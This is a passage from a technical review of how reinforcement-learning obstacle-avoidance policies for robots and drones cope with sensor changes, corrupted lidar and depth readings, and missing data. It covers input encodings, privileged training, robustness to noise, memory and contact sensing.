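The result always has 20 numbers, however many points the lidar returns. At most 20 of those points, which the paper calls support points, determine the numbers. Removing any other point doesn't change them, which should help when returns go missing. But a single false return can replace several of the 20 values. If a whole sector is blocked, it contributes no points, so it looks much like open space.

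Zhang and colleagues trained the policy with soft actor-critic, another reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated lidar with a full-circle view, a beam every 0.33° and a range of 5 m. They then tested it on seven lidar layouts without retraining, with 100 runs per layout in each of three unfamiliar scenes. It succeeded in about 90% of runs with lidars whose beams were at most 1° apart. A fully connected network that takes a list of measured distances as input did worse on every layout, and the difference grew as the beams became sparser.

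This is good evidence that one policy can work with several lidars, but it succeeded over only a narrow range of changes. Only three of the seven layouts, including the training lidar's, had beams that close together. The other four had beams 10° or 20° apart. At 20°, an object up to 35 cm wide can stand undetected between two beams just 1 m from the lidar, whatever the input format. Both tests with a moved lidar used the 20° model, so they don't show how well the policy handles a displaced lidar with dense beams.

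The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of using points. Zhang and colleagues filled the fixed network's missing readings with the maximum range, which marks the gaps between sparse beams as free space. Copying the nearest reading would have been a stronger baseline.

A real robot using the support-point policy also reached five targets in a row with a lidar that had a 270° view and a 30 m range. This test did change the sensor, but it covered only one course.

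In *Robust RL-based map-less local planning*, Leiva Castro (2020) also trained policies on 2D point sets of varying size and reported that users can swap or combine sensors at deployment. The network computes 512 features for each point, and Zhang and colleagues note that it processed only 128 points to run in real time. They also observed that the real robot strayed far from a straight line even when nothing was in the way.

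### Using the reciprocal of distance

The support-point input uses 1/d instead of the distance d, which makes it less sensitive to a change in the sensor's maximum range. In open space, the input is 0.2 with a 5 m lidar and 0.03 with a 30 m one. This difference of 0.17 is smaller than the change of 0.5 when an obstacle moves from 50 to 40 cm away.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *IPAPRec*, studied this kind of conversion in detail. Their software divides the scan into groups of neighbouring beams, keeps the nearest distance y in each, and converts it to

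1 / (y − β),

where β is a number that the network learns along with the policy. A normalised version scales the result so that the smallest possible distance gives 1.

Converting each distance y to 1/y makes small differences between nearby obstacles easier to detect, and these differences can determine whether a gap is wide enough for the robot. For a lidar that measures from 0.2 to 30 m, distances below 1 m occupy 2.7% of the input range if the software uses y directly and 81% if it uses 1/y.

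The normalised version raised average success in unfamiliar simulated scenes from 62.2% to 90.3% across four combinations of network and training room. These are the best rates reached during training, so a fresh test might give somewhat lower rates. In an outdoor trial, a real robot completed all seven tasks with IPAPRec and none with raw distances. The policy using raw distances had trained in crowded rooms, so its training probably hadn't included distances as long as those outdoors.

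The improvement applies to a change of scene. Each policy used the same type of lidar in training and testing, so the results don't show that IPAPRec lets a robot change sensors.

### Telling the policy which camera it has

Another approach is to add a description of the sensor to the network's input. *AlphaNav* (Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) does this for a colour camera, using eight numbers that describe the camera's focal lengths, image centre, height and tilt, and the robot's width and turning radius. The network uses these numbers to adjust the features it extracts from the current image. The camera also varied during training.

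Without retraining, the policy kept 89% of its success rate when the camera's tilt changed by 30° and 71% when its field of view shrank from 90° to 60°. It kept only 23% when the field of view widened to 120°. The wider view shrinks objects in the centre of the image to about 58% of their usual width, which may explain part of the loss.

The system learned to follow written route instructions by imitation, without reinforcement learning, and its success rate does not measure collisions. It is still a useful warning that a policy may not work with every camera even when it has the camera's dimensions.

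### Using tracked obstacles as the input

A policy can also work without raw sensor readings, as in Hart and Okhrin's noise tests. In *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2021) give the policy five numbers for each nearby person or robot: two for position, two for velocity and one for radius. A recurrent network processes each neighbour's numbers in turn and compresses them all into a vector of fixed length, so the number of neighbours can vary.

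The policy can then stay the same when the sensor changes, as long as the tracking software still supplies the same five numbers. Everett and colleagues demonstrated their learned policy on four small drones and on a ground vehicle that moved among pedestrians at walking speed.

The drawback is that the policy depends completely on the tracker. If the tracker misses a person, the policy has no information about them. Velocity is also easy to get wrong. If the tracker calculates it from two positions measured a tenth of a second apart, each with an independent error of 5 cm, the error in velocity is √2 × 0.05/0.1, or about 0.7 m/s, roughly half a normal walking speed. Averaging over more frames reduces this error but delays the response when someone changes direction.

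Representing obstacles as circles works better for people than for buildings. A wall 5 m long would need a circle with a radius of 2.5 m, which would block much of the free space beside it, so walls need another representation or a separate controller. If the tracker is a trained network, a new sensor may require retraining the tracker instead of the policy.

### A drone with three range sensors

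Even a working sensor leaves some directions unmeasured. In *The Impact of LiDAR Configuration on Goal-Based Navigation*, Olayemi, Van and colleagues (2023) looked for cheaper alternatives to wide-view lidars and calculated an initial field of view from the sensor's width and the minimum safe distance. They considered only static obstacles ahead, for which a narrow view may be enough.

The drone in *Learning-Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance for a UAV Using Only Three Range Sensors* (Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar, 2026) measures only three distances, to the front, left and right. It flies forward at constant speed, and a PPO policy controls how fast it turns.

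The software keeps a small map centred on the drone. Each reading adds a blurred spot to the map. The spot shifts as the drone moves and loses 5% of its strength at each step, so half is left after about 14 steps. The policy receives the map reduced to 8 × 8 cells, together with the current and previous distance and direction to the goal.

The drone can also weave from side to side when it would otherwise fly straight, so its beams cover more of the scene. The table gives success rates in the most crowded simulated scenes, which were an area 5 m across with eight obstacles and one 20 m across with 32. Half of the obstacles moved.

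| Controller | Small area | Large area |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without map | 79% | 62% |
| Policy without map, weaving | 81% | 62% |
| Policy with map | 88% | 79% |
| Policy with map, weaving | 94% | 83% |
| Model predictive control | 90% | 71% |

Weaving hardly helped without the map, probably because the policy then had only the current and previous readings. Measuring in more directions helps only if the drone retains those measurements.

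In the real-world experiments, a palm-sized drone flew in a 1.63 × 2 m area using a policy retrained in another simulator. It collided in one of its three flights among four thin cylinders. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar explain that the obstacle was in a blind spot between the range sensor and the outer edge of the propellers. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no collisions in these experiments.

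This can happen because the front sensor's beam is much thinner than the drone. The cylinders had a radius of 5 cm, so the beam hits one only if its centre lies within 5 cm of the drone's path, while the drone hits it if the centre lies within 5 cm plus half the drone's width. The front sensor therefore cannot detect a cylinder whose centre lies between these two distances, even though it is in the drone's way.

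Whether the drone avoided the obstacle depended on its route. It was not weaving when it crashed. In the next flight, a slightly different goal made it turn more sharply, and the right-hand sensor partly detected the same obstacle in time. A rear-facing sensor could cover another blind area, but Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar expect to retrain the policy after adding one, even though the map would keep its format.

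### Penalising obstacles that the camera cannot see

Like Kulkarni and Alexis's drone, a drone can reduce the danger from blind areas by moving only where its camera points. Azad, Huang and Li (2026), in *ClearNav*, attribute most collisions of earlier policies in clutter to motion in directions outside the camera's view. They trained a policy with a depth camera that covers 89° and added three terms to the training loss. One rewards turning the camera towards the upcoming path, another penalises sideways motion, and the third penalises speed near obstacles:

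speed × exp( −2 · max(d − δ, 0) ).

Here d is the distance to the nearest surface in any direction and δ is a safety margin. At 3 m/s, the penalty is 3 within the margin and about 0.4 at one metre beyond it.

The simulator supplies d exactly, as privileged information, even when the nearest surface is behind the drone. The policy can therefore receive different penalties for the same behaviour in two situations that produce identical images, if only one has a wall behind the drone. It can respond correctly only if its recurrent memory contains some information about the wall. Otherwise, it has to learn a compromise, such as slowing down wherever unseen walls are likely. Azad and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation.

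The training method also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy using derivatives calculated through the simulated physics, instead of estimating from sampled rewards which actions worked.

In 2,304 simulated flights per policy, the three terms and a wider range of training speeds raised success from 90.3% to 97.1% and cut collisions from 8.2% to 2.9%. In a separate test, both policies received the same speed commands and differed only in the penalty for speed near obstacles. The penalty cut collisions from 8.4% to 2.6%, so it helped despite including unseen surfaces. Azad and colleagues did not train a version that counts only visible surfaces, which would show whether including unseen ones does any harm.

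With moving obstacles, success rose from 64.0% to 73.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. All of these simulated tests used the same camera as in training. The software sets invalid depth readings to the maximum distance, so a blocked part of the camera's view would look like open space.

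## Does training on corrupted readings help?

A policy may handle corrupted readings better if its training included some. A simulator can produce them easily because it has the exact distance to every surface and can corrupt each reading however engineers choose. It can also give the uncorrupted data to other networks that help with training, such as the critic, which estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses this estimate to assess which of the policy's actions turned out well.

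The methods differ mainly in where the clean data enter.

| Method | What the policy reads in training | Where clean data enter | What stays off the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Corrupted readings | Only in the reward | Critic |
| Denoising encoder | Latent vector of a corrupted reading | Target for the decoder | Decoder, critic |
| Privileged critic | Corrupted readings | Input to the critic | Critic |
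| Privileged teacher | Corrupted readings | Input to a teacher that the policy imitates | Teacher |

Engineers can combine two methods. For example, Foo and colleagues train their lidar encoder to reconstruct clean scans and can also give the critic exact geometry.

### Rebuilding the clean scan

A depth camera beside a robot arm also sees the arm, which can hide the obstacles behind it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, trained an encoder to handle this:

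1. A conventional controller moves a simulated arm among random obstacles while the simulator records what a camera would see.
2. Software divides the workspace into 5 cm cells and marks those that contain a measured point.
3. The encoder reads these cells, the arm's joint positions and the network's previous prediction. The decoder has to mark the cells that really contain an obstacle, leaving out the arm and its tool.
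4. The encoder is then frozen, and a policy learns from its latent vector by reinforcement learning.

This encoder was compared with three alternatives in 20,000 simulated runs. The table gives results for two modes, one that forbids all contact and one that allows the tool to make contact.

| Source of the policy's input | Success, no contact | Body collision, no contact | Success, tool contact | Body collision, tool contact |
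|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained with the policy | 10.0% | 2.51% | 11.0% | 6.48% |
| Autoencoder that reproduces its input | 47.7% | 0.86% | 59.3% | 1.68% |
| Map with the arm filtered out, then autoencoder | 54.1% | 1.06% | 72.8% | 2.44% |
| Encoder trained to output the true obstacles | 67.3% | 0.42% | 82.5% | 0.82% |

Training the encoder to reconstruct the true obstacles instead of its input halved the collisions of the arm's body and raised success by about 20 points. It did not reduce the tool's collisions in the no-contact mode (1.31% against 1.27%). The encoder also receives its previous prediction, which lets it retain surfaces that the arm now hides and may explain part of the gain. The comparison supports using a clean target, but Lee and colleagues did not train a version on perfect camera data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the corruption.

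The encoder also cannot learn from a clean target what a gap hides. Suppose that, in the training scenes, a gap of a certain shape hides a wall 6 m away nine times in ten and a pole 2 m away once in ten. A decoder trained on squared error does best by predicting the average, 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6 m, so the pole almost disappears from the reconstruction.

### Giving the critic or a teacher clean data

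Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning of UAV Autonomous Navigation Using Privileged Information*, used a privileged critic for a simulated drone. To corrupt the policy's depth image, they set 0.5% of the pixels to the smallest or largest possible value, added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 on a scale from 0 to 255, and then applied motion blur. The policy's position and speed data were also noisy. The critic received clean versions of all these inputs.

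Their training algorithm, TD3, keeps two critics, Q₁ and Q₂. Each learns to predict

y = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ),

where r is the reward just received and γ = 0.99 discounts later rewards. The next state s′ is clean, but the policy chooses the next action a′ from the noisy reading. The critics can therefore learn what an action is worth without also having to learn to see through the noise. The policy still has to do that, and it adjusts its actions to raise the critics' predictions.

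In 30 test flights through the training scene, the drone succeeded 26 times with Wang and colleagues' method and 10 times with ordinary TD3. In a new scene, it succeeded 23 and 8 times. The critic's input could explain these large gaps, but so could other differences between the methods. Wang and colleagues' method collects experience from several drones at once, while ordinary TD3 does not. The reward also differs. The penalty for flying near an obstacle comes from an exact map when privileged information is used, and otherwise from the depth image, which omits anything outside the camera's view.

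Wang and colleagues also trained versions with only the privileged information or only the extra drones. The privileged version reached higher success by the end of training, which supports the idea that clean data helps. But this comparison does not separate the effect of the critic's input from that of the change in reward. All versions trained and flew with the same kind of noise, so none was tested under a sensor shift.

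*Anticipatory Risk-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe Flight Through Dynamic Clutter* (2026) still uses this method. Its critic receives the exact motion of the drone and of every moving obstacle, while the policy receives only camera-based input.

A privileged teacher goes further by supplying the actions themselves. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) gave an expert program an exact 3D point cloud, the drone's exact state and unlimited computing time. The expert program sampled many collision-free paths, and the policy learned to propose similar paths from depth images instead of the point cloud. This is imitation learning, so the policy never learns from a reward.

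A teacher can also help when it has itself learned from corrupted images. Jiang and colleagues tested this on ETPNav, a system that follows written instructions, and measured how much of its success rate on clean images it kept under corruption. With faults in the depth image, it kept 67% after training on corruption that changed every frame and 72% after training on corruption that changed every run. A student trained to follow such a teacher kept 85%. With faults in the colour image, the three scores were much closer, at 89%, 92% and 93%. ETPNav does not learn by reinforcement learning, and its success rate does not measure collisions.

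### Copying the sensor's own errors

Random noise is easy to add, but it doesn't reproduce the causes of sensor errors. Loquercio and colleagues instead simulate how a stereo camera measures depth. The simulator renders two images, and a matching algorithm calculates depth from the pair. Blank walls and repeated patterns then cause errors in training for the same reason they do with a real camera. The policy receives this imperfect depth, while the expert receives the exact point cloud.

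Yu and colleagues used the same idea for their reinforcement learning drone, but their VAE learns to reproduce the stereo-matched depth images it receives, errors included, instead of clean ones. They still had to train the encoder further on real images before flying, so simulating the matching step did not remove all of the difference between simulated and real images. The rendered textures and lighting also have to be realistic, because the matching errors depend on them.

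Dutta and colleagues use a simpler method that doesn't require simulating two cameras. Their training images come with a measure of confidence for each pixel, and they scale the added noise by it, so the noise is stronger in some parts of the image than in others.

These are good reasons to expect a smaller sensor shift, but measuring the benefit would require a second policy trained on perfect depth and flown on the same course with the same real camera.

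### Tests with the same corruption as in training

*NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) reports one of the largest direct comparisons. Its PPO policy receives 144 distances, measured up to 4 m from the robot, rather than a raw scan. Software measures these distances in a map it builds from a lidar, a depth camera or both. A tracker adds the position, speed and radius of up to five moving obstacles.

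They first trained each policy on clean data. They then trained some versions further, at a lower learning rate, with five disturbances:

- random noise on the distances, tracked obstacles and robot's own state
- a 30% chance that a tracked obstacle goes missing
- input delays of up to 0.1 seconds
- command delays of up to 0.04 seconds
- a change of up to 40% in how strongly the robot responds to speed commands.

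All the tests included these disturbances. The table averages success over three levels of clutter, with 10,000 runs at each level.

| Policy network | Further training with disturbances | Fixed obstacles only | Fixed and moving obstacles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current readings only | No | 99.3% | 86.4% | 92.85% |
| Current readings only | Yes | 68.8% | 85.8% | 77.30% |
| With two seconds of history | No | 99.7% | 81.3% | 90.54% |
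| With two seconds of history | Yes | 99.9% | 88.3% | 94.08% |

The extra training cut failures among moving obstacles by more than a third for the network with history. It made the network without history much worse, but only in scenes where nothing moved. One possible reason is that leaving out 30% of moving obstacles during training made an empty list of them ambiguous. Without history, the network cannot tell an empty scene from a tracking failure, and may hesitate unnecessarily. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation. Runs that time out also count as failures, so the additional failures were not necessarily crashes.

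So many test runs keep chance differences between the tests very small, but they do not measure how much the results would vary if the policies were retrained. The five disturbances were also applied together. When Xu and colleagues applied them one at a time to the policy with history that was trained only on clean readings, missing obstacles lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points and each of the others lowered it by about one to three, so sensor noise was a minor part of the problem in this system.

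An earlier experiment varied only the noise. In *Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty*, Joshi, Kapur and Kandath (2023) trained three PPO policies for a drone that receives its distances to the goal and to the nearest obstacle as input. Errors in the drone's position estimate shift both distances. They trained one policy without noise, one with noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and one with a standard deviation of 1 m.

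The policy trained on clean data almost never succeeded with 2 m of noise. The policy trained with 0.1 m of noise still succeeded in 56% of runs with 3 m, thirty times the noise in its training. Training with a little noise thus protected against much more noise of the same kind. However, this result is about position errors, which shift every obstacle together and don't hide any of them.

### Does training on one corruption protect against another?

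*REDACT* (2026) trained the same type of network for walking robots separately on each of four kinds of damaged depth image, then tested each version on all four. Training with random noise helped against flying pixels, and training with flying pixels helped against random noise, probably because both alter distances across the whole image. Protection carried over less between the other pairs.

*REDACT* also introduced a policy with a different design, trained without any damaged images. It outperformed the networks trained on corrupted images when the faults were absent from their training. Under random noise and flying pixels, it outperformed even the networks trained on those faults. A policy can therefore be robust without training on corruption, and such training may not be the best approach. However, these results come from walking over rough ground and may not carry over to steering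 around obstacles, since misjudging a step is a different error from failing to detect a pole.

Joshi and colleagues also tested the policies with a constant position error along each axis instead of random noise. None had been trained on this kind of error. The policy trained on clean data failed completely once the error reached about 0.16 m. The policy trained with slight noise kept its success rate up to about 0.11 m, but succeeded in only about 35% of runs at 0.12 m.

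Surprisingly, adding random noise on top of the constant error helped, raising that 35% to over 70%. On a real drone with a constant error of 0.15 m, each policy failed all five of its flights, but with 0.8 m of added noise, each succeeded in all five. With 1.3 m of noise, the two policies together succeeded in one of ten flights.

The size of the goal probably explains this result. The drone had to come within 0.1 m of the goal, so a constant error of 0.15 m could make it stop outside without hitting anything. Random noise would make it wander, sometimes into the goal. If so, adding noise helps the drone reach the goal but doesn't help it avoid obstacles, and the result doesn't justify adding noise to a lidar.

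Two experiments described earlier also tested faults that were absent from training. In RobustNav, training a reinforcement learning agent on altered images improved its performance with a narrower field of view but worsened it with dirt on the lens. In the DeFM grasping experiment, the policy with a frozen VAE was trained with several faults at once, but its success rate fell close to zero with the errors of a different depth camera.

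Some studies that seem relevant lack the necessary comparison. Xu and colleagues moved their best policy to a second simulator with different physics and sensor models, where it succeeded in 81% to 94% of runs among moving obstacles. They did not move the version trained without disturbances to that simulator. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026), an imitation learning study, switches off cameras and lidar during training for two of its networks but not for two others. The networks also differ in architecture, so the effect of this training is hard to isolate.

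None of these experiments trains a collision avoidance policy on one range sensor fault, tests it on another, and compares it with the same policy trained on clean scans. The best evidence, which comes from related tasks, suggests that training on one fault also protects against faults that change the readings in a similar way, but that it can fail to help with other faults or even make performance worse.

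### The cost on clean data

Corruption in training can either help or harm a policy when the sensor works perfectly. When Joshi and colleagues tested three policies without noise, the policies succeeded in about 60%, 72% and nearly 0% of runs, in order of increasing training noise. Joshi and colleagues think slight noise made the policy explore more during training. For the policy trained with the strongest noise, perfect readings were a sensor shift. It started to work only when the test noise reached 0.3 m, where its success rate jumped to 50%.

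Keeping some clean examples in the training set seems sensible, because Sawant and colleagues' encoder was more accurate on both clean and damaged images when its training set included clean ones. Xu and colleagues trained on clean data first and added disturbances in a second stage. They compared policies with and without the second stage, but every test included disturbances, so the comparison does not show how that stage affects performance on clean data.

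### Teaching the policy to ignore corruption

Training can also explicitly penalise a policy for changing its behaviour when its input is corrupted. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation and Spoofing* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) tries this with small delivery aircraft that broadcast their GPS positions to each other. Each aircraft follows a fixed route and can only speed up, slow down or hold its speed. The corrupted data are position reports rather than range readings.

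Training has two stages. PPO first trains a policy and critic on correct reports, and the software keeps a frozen copy of both. A second policy then trains on reports that are wrong with probability R. The wrong report is

Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S)),

where S is the true traffic situation, V is the frozen critic's estimate of future reward, and κ limits the error in each number. The limits are 60 m for position, 2 m/s for speed and 5° for heading. The formula moves every number as far as allowed in the direction that lowers the critic's estimate. This approximates the worst report in a single calculation, without a search.

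Two penalties then join the usual PPO loss, and both use the KL divergence from the VAE loss:

- invariance: KL( π(S) ‖ π(Ξ) ), which is small if the new policy π chooses alike from correct and corrupted reports
- anchoring: KL( π₀(S) ‖ π(S) ), which is small if it also behaves like the frozen policy π₀ on correct reports.

With only the invariance penalty, training became unstable, and the aircraft had many near-collisions even when every report was correct. Zongo and colleagues attribute this to a collapse of what the network had learned. This could happen because the invariance penalty is zero for a policy that responds identically to every input, much as a collapsed VAE gives every scan the same latent vector. Anchoring penalises such a policy for differing from the frozen policy, which does respond to traffic. Anchoring alone preserved normal behaviour but failed at high rates of corruption.

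The policy trained with both penalties kept near-collisions (aircraft within 100 m of each other) close to zero until about 35% of reports were wrong. The policy trained only on correct reports did so until about 25% were wrong. When 95% were wrong, the first policy averaged roughly five near-collisions per simulated run and the second roughly 18. The two policies were about equally safe when all reports were correct.

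Zongo and colleagues point out that they did not compare their method with training on ordinary noise, which might have worked just as well. The errors they used are also independent from one second to the next, while a real attacker could shift a reported position slowly and consistently.

Whether training helps also depends on the choice of attack. If the critic has learned that close traffic is bad, the formula will tend to make other aircraft appear closer than they are. This error is more like the false obstacles created by fog than the missing obstacle behind a glass door. For a range sensor, the invariance penalty could even do harm. If one scan shows a pole and its corrupted copy does not, a policy without memory can treat both alike only by ignoring the pole or by avoiding poles that may not exist.

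### How closely does synthetic corruption resemble fog, dust, rain and glass?

*A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (Felix, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for damaging real lidar scans in controlled ways. It can delete 15 to 40% of the points, add noise of 1 to 5 cm, narrow the view by 10 to 40°, remove whole clusters of points, thin out the scan, or distort it as if the sensor had moved. Each setting has four levels of severity. Because the tool starts from real scans, it keeps the sensor's scanning pattern and normal errors.

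It imitates the effects of bad conditions and not their causes. Felix and colleagues state that it does not explicitly model the density of fog or the weakening of the signal by rain. The difference shows in where the errors fall:

| Condition | What a real lidar may report | What the simulated version does |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | Fewer distant returns, and false points between sensor and object | Deletes points at random regardless of distance, and scatters false points around the true ones |
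| Dust | A solid-looking cloud near the sensor | Has no setting that adds a cloud |
| Glass | The surface behind the pane | Deletes clusters of points, which leaves a gap |
| Film on the sensor's window | The same directions missing in every scan | Can narrow the view, but places removed clusters at random |

According to the earlier formula, fog with a visibility of about 50 m reduces the echo from an object 25 m away to 5% of its strength in clear air, but the echo from an object 5 m away only to 55%. Random deletion removes the same share of points at both distances. Training a policy with random deletion therefore exposes it to the loss of nearby obstacles, which this fog would often leave visible, but not to the false points that fog creates in front of them.

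The amount of missing data may also be wrong. In the wheelchair test reported in *AVD*, mist and dust each removed less than the framework's minimum of 15%, and only a film on the window removed more. Denser fog or dust would remove more, but in mild conditions the remaining readings may be more dangerous than the missing ones.

Felix and colleagues tested their damaged scans on software that builds a map and tracks the sensor's position in it. They did not test policies, or compare the damaged scans with scans recorded in fog, dust or rain, or through glass. The same damage settings had very different effects on different lidars. In one office, going from the mildest to the most severe setting raised one program's average position error from 0.44 to 6.25 m with a Livox Avia lidar, but only from 0.041 to 0.045 m with a Livox Mid-360. Engineers who copy a noise model from another robot may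 therefore be training for a much easier or much harder problem than they will face with their own sensor.

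## Can memory or a second sense make up for a failing sensor?

When part of an image is missing, a policy needs earlier readings or another sensor to determine what is there, even if it was trained on corrupted readings. However, memory can preserve false readings as well as true ones, and a second sensor can do harm if the policy combines the two sensors' readings badly.

### How a recurrent network carries information between frames

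A recurrent network passes a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one frame to the next. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation via End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, give the update for a common type, the gated recurrent unit (GRU):

hₜ = z · hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) · h̃ₜ.

Here h̃ₜ is a proposed new state, which the network computes from the current reading and the old state. The gate z lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much of the old state the network keeps. Long short-term memory (LSTM), the other common type, has separate gates for forgetting old information and writing new information.

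If z stays at 0.9 and the camera delivers ten images per second, 59% of the old state remains after half a second without usable images. That may be enough to finish steering around an obstacle. After three seconds, only 4% remains.

False readings enter the state through the same formula. A single false frame supplies a tenth of the new state, and a two-second fault replaces 88% of the state. Once the sensor recovers, the false share of the state halves about every seven frames. Raising z to 0.99 would preserve 74% of the state through a three-second dropout, but false information would then take about seven seconds to halve.

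A trained network recomputes z for every entry at each frame, so it can keep its state when an image goes blank and update it quickly otherwise. It will probably learn to do this only if its training includes blank images. A lidar reading through a glass door is harder to reject because it looks like an ordinary reading of free space.

### A memory trained to predict the next image

Hoeller, Wellhausen and colleagues built this kind of memory for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning a State Representation and Navigation in Cluttered and Dynamic Environments* (2021). A VAE compresses each depth image to 32 numbers. An LSTM combines these with the camera's motion into a belief state of 128 numbers, and a PPO policy takes the belief state and the goal as input.

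The VAE learns from about 50,000 simulated and 20,000 real images. Its decoder must produce a filtered version of each image, in which software has filled holes, smoothed away noise and enlarged objects. As with the Deep Collision Encoder, the robot does not have to run this software.

The LSTM then learns to predict the next latent vector l. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each entry, and training minimises

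Σ [ (l − μ)² / 2σ² + ln σ ],

plus a KL term like the VAE's. The first part penalises errors, and the second discourages the network from claiming a large uncertainty everywhere. The best σ for a given situation matches the typical size of the error. A second version of the network has to reconstruct the past sequence of latent vectors and predict several future ones.

When images stop arriving, the LSTM can use its own predictions as input. In one example, Hoeller and colleagues withheld images for a second. The predicted images blurred and the network's uncertainty estimate, σ, rose, then fell again when real images returned. The network could thus keep predicting through a short dropout, but the policy did not use σ.

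Memory reduced collisions in simulation. Among fixed obstacles, the collision rate was 13% for a policy that received only the current latent vector and 3% for policies with either belief state. Among moving obstacles, the rates were 25% and 13%. The policy without memory often steered around an obstacle, then hit it after it left the camera's view.

The networks still forgot objects that had been out of view for several steps. Hoeller and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which most predictions concern the next frame and few concern an object that reappears much later.

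On the real robot, the policy coped with noisy depth images and avoided people who deliberately blocked its path. The robot could still hit a wall it had seen earlier once the camera turned away. Hoeller and colleagues give no counts for these trials. Policies trained end to end never reached the goal on the robot, but they were trained without real images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of memory.

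The filtered target also cut the collision rate from 30% to 8% in simulations with unfamiliar objects. On the robot, a system trained without filtering behaved erratically and so did not reach its goal. The experiments therefore support using memory to compensate for a narrow view and filtering to handle noisy images. They do not measure how many crashes memory prevents when the camera fails during a run.

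### Remembering places as well as times

When a robot turns, an obstacle that was ahead is now to one side, so the robot's memory has to update the obstacle's direction as well as store it. Yang and colleagues found that standard recurrent networks retain the order of events well but are poor at combining views from different positions. A modified recurrent unit designed to combine them improved long-range navigation by 23.5% overall.

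A poor memory of places does not always show up in a robot's results. *Remember Where You Walk* (Magnus, Bohlinger and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-legged robot to explore mazes with several kinds of memory. The paper's own design stores information in a 50 × 50 grid and updates only the cells around the robot's estimated position. As the robot explored, this design cut the error in a reconstruction of the maze from 0.33 to 0.1. The other networks either remembered only a few nearby walls or predicted walls in free space. The robot nevertheless explored similar amounts of the maze with every design, between 65.4% and 82.8%.

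The grid keeps each cell unchanged until the robot returns, so its contents do not fade during a long dropout. A false wall would also remain until then. An error in the estimated position could put a real wall in the wrong cell, although the training included position errors of up to 20 cm, the width of one cell.

### Feeling an obstacle that the sensor missed

Memory cannot help with an obstacle that no sensor detected, but a robot can still respond to the obstacle after touching it. In *Resilient Legged Local Navigation*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained ANYmal to respond to such contact. They placed obstacles and pits in the simulator but marked some of them as safe ground on the policy's map, so the robot could collide with an obstacle or step into a pit without warning.

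The policy also senses the robot's own body (proprioception) through recent accelerations, joint positions, joint speeds and motor torques. A collision changes these signals, but so does ordinary walking, so the policy has to learn which patterns indicate contact. Jin and colleagues show on their project page that an accelerometer alone detects collisions poorly. Ten times a second, the policy sends a velocity command to a separate walking controller.

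Training uses a privileged critic that receives the true map and the directions of contact forces. An added penalty pulls the output of the policy's LSTM towards the critic's latent vector. The policy can reduce this penalty by inferring its real surroundings from its faulty map and the contact it senses.

Jin and colleagues avoided two simpler methods. One was to learn from a teacher that sees every obstacle, but such a teacher never collides, so it cannot demonstrate how to recover from a collision. The other was to train a decoder to reproduce the true map, but the decoder would have to fill in large areas that the robot has never touched.

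The table gives success rates within 18 seconds for the policy, a classical planner, and the same type of policy trained with everything visible.

| Test | Classical planner | Trained with everything visible | Trained with half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, all visible | 100% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Obstacles, half visible | 61% | 54.0% | 92.0% |
| Obstacles, none visible | 53% | 33.3% | 84.0% |
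| Pits, all visible | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Pits, half visible | 77% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Pits, none visible | 57% | 57.3% | 93.0% |

The two learned policies had the same inputs and memory, so the extra sense helped little without training on hidden obstacles. The planner did best when the map was correct, partly because it received a larger map.

These successes include runs with collisions. With every obstacle hidden, the robot averaged 4.6 body contacts per run, counted every tenth of a second, compared with 48.3 under the policy trained with everything visible. This is a large improvement for a sturdy walking robot, but in most other studies even one contact would count as a crash.

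Replacing the LSTM with a network that has no memory did little harm, but removing the penalty that draws the LSTM's output towards the critic's latent vector lowered performance in every test. Jin and colleagues suggest that a robot can sidestep an obstacle it is touching without remembering anything. Hoeller and colleagues' robot had no sense of contact and needed memory to keep track of anything outside its view.

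Contact can reveal an obstacle that is missing from the map, but it cannot show that a mapped obstacle is false, because the policy always avoids areas that the map marks as blocked. A cloud of dust mapped as an obstacle could therefore stop the robot. The policy also failed with kinds of map noise that were absent from its training.

### Why contact comes too late for a fast drone

*Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) reports a learned drone policy flying at up to 3.8 m/s under trees. Suppose the drone needs 0.1 seconds to react and can then brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is

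3.8 × 0.1 + 3.8² / (2 × 5) ≈ 1.8 m.

The drone must detect a trunk from at least that far away to stop in time, and touch detects it only on impact. Hitting the trunk at full speed is like falling from 74 cm, and a damaged propeller can no longer hold the drone up. At 1 m/s, the top speed in Hoeller and colleagues' experiments, the equivalent fall is only 5 cm, and a walking robot can usually stay standing.

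A slow drone with guards around its propellers might survive a light touch and use it as evidence of an obstacle. A faster drone has to get the missing information from memory or from another sensor that works at a distance. Hong and colleagues' drone, for example, uses a recurrent network much like the one Hoeller and colleagues used.

### A learned gate between body sense and terrain sensing

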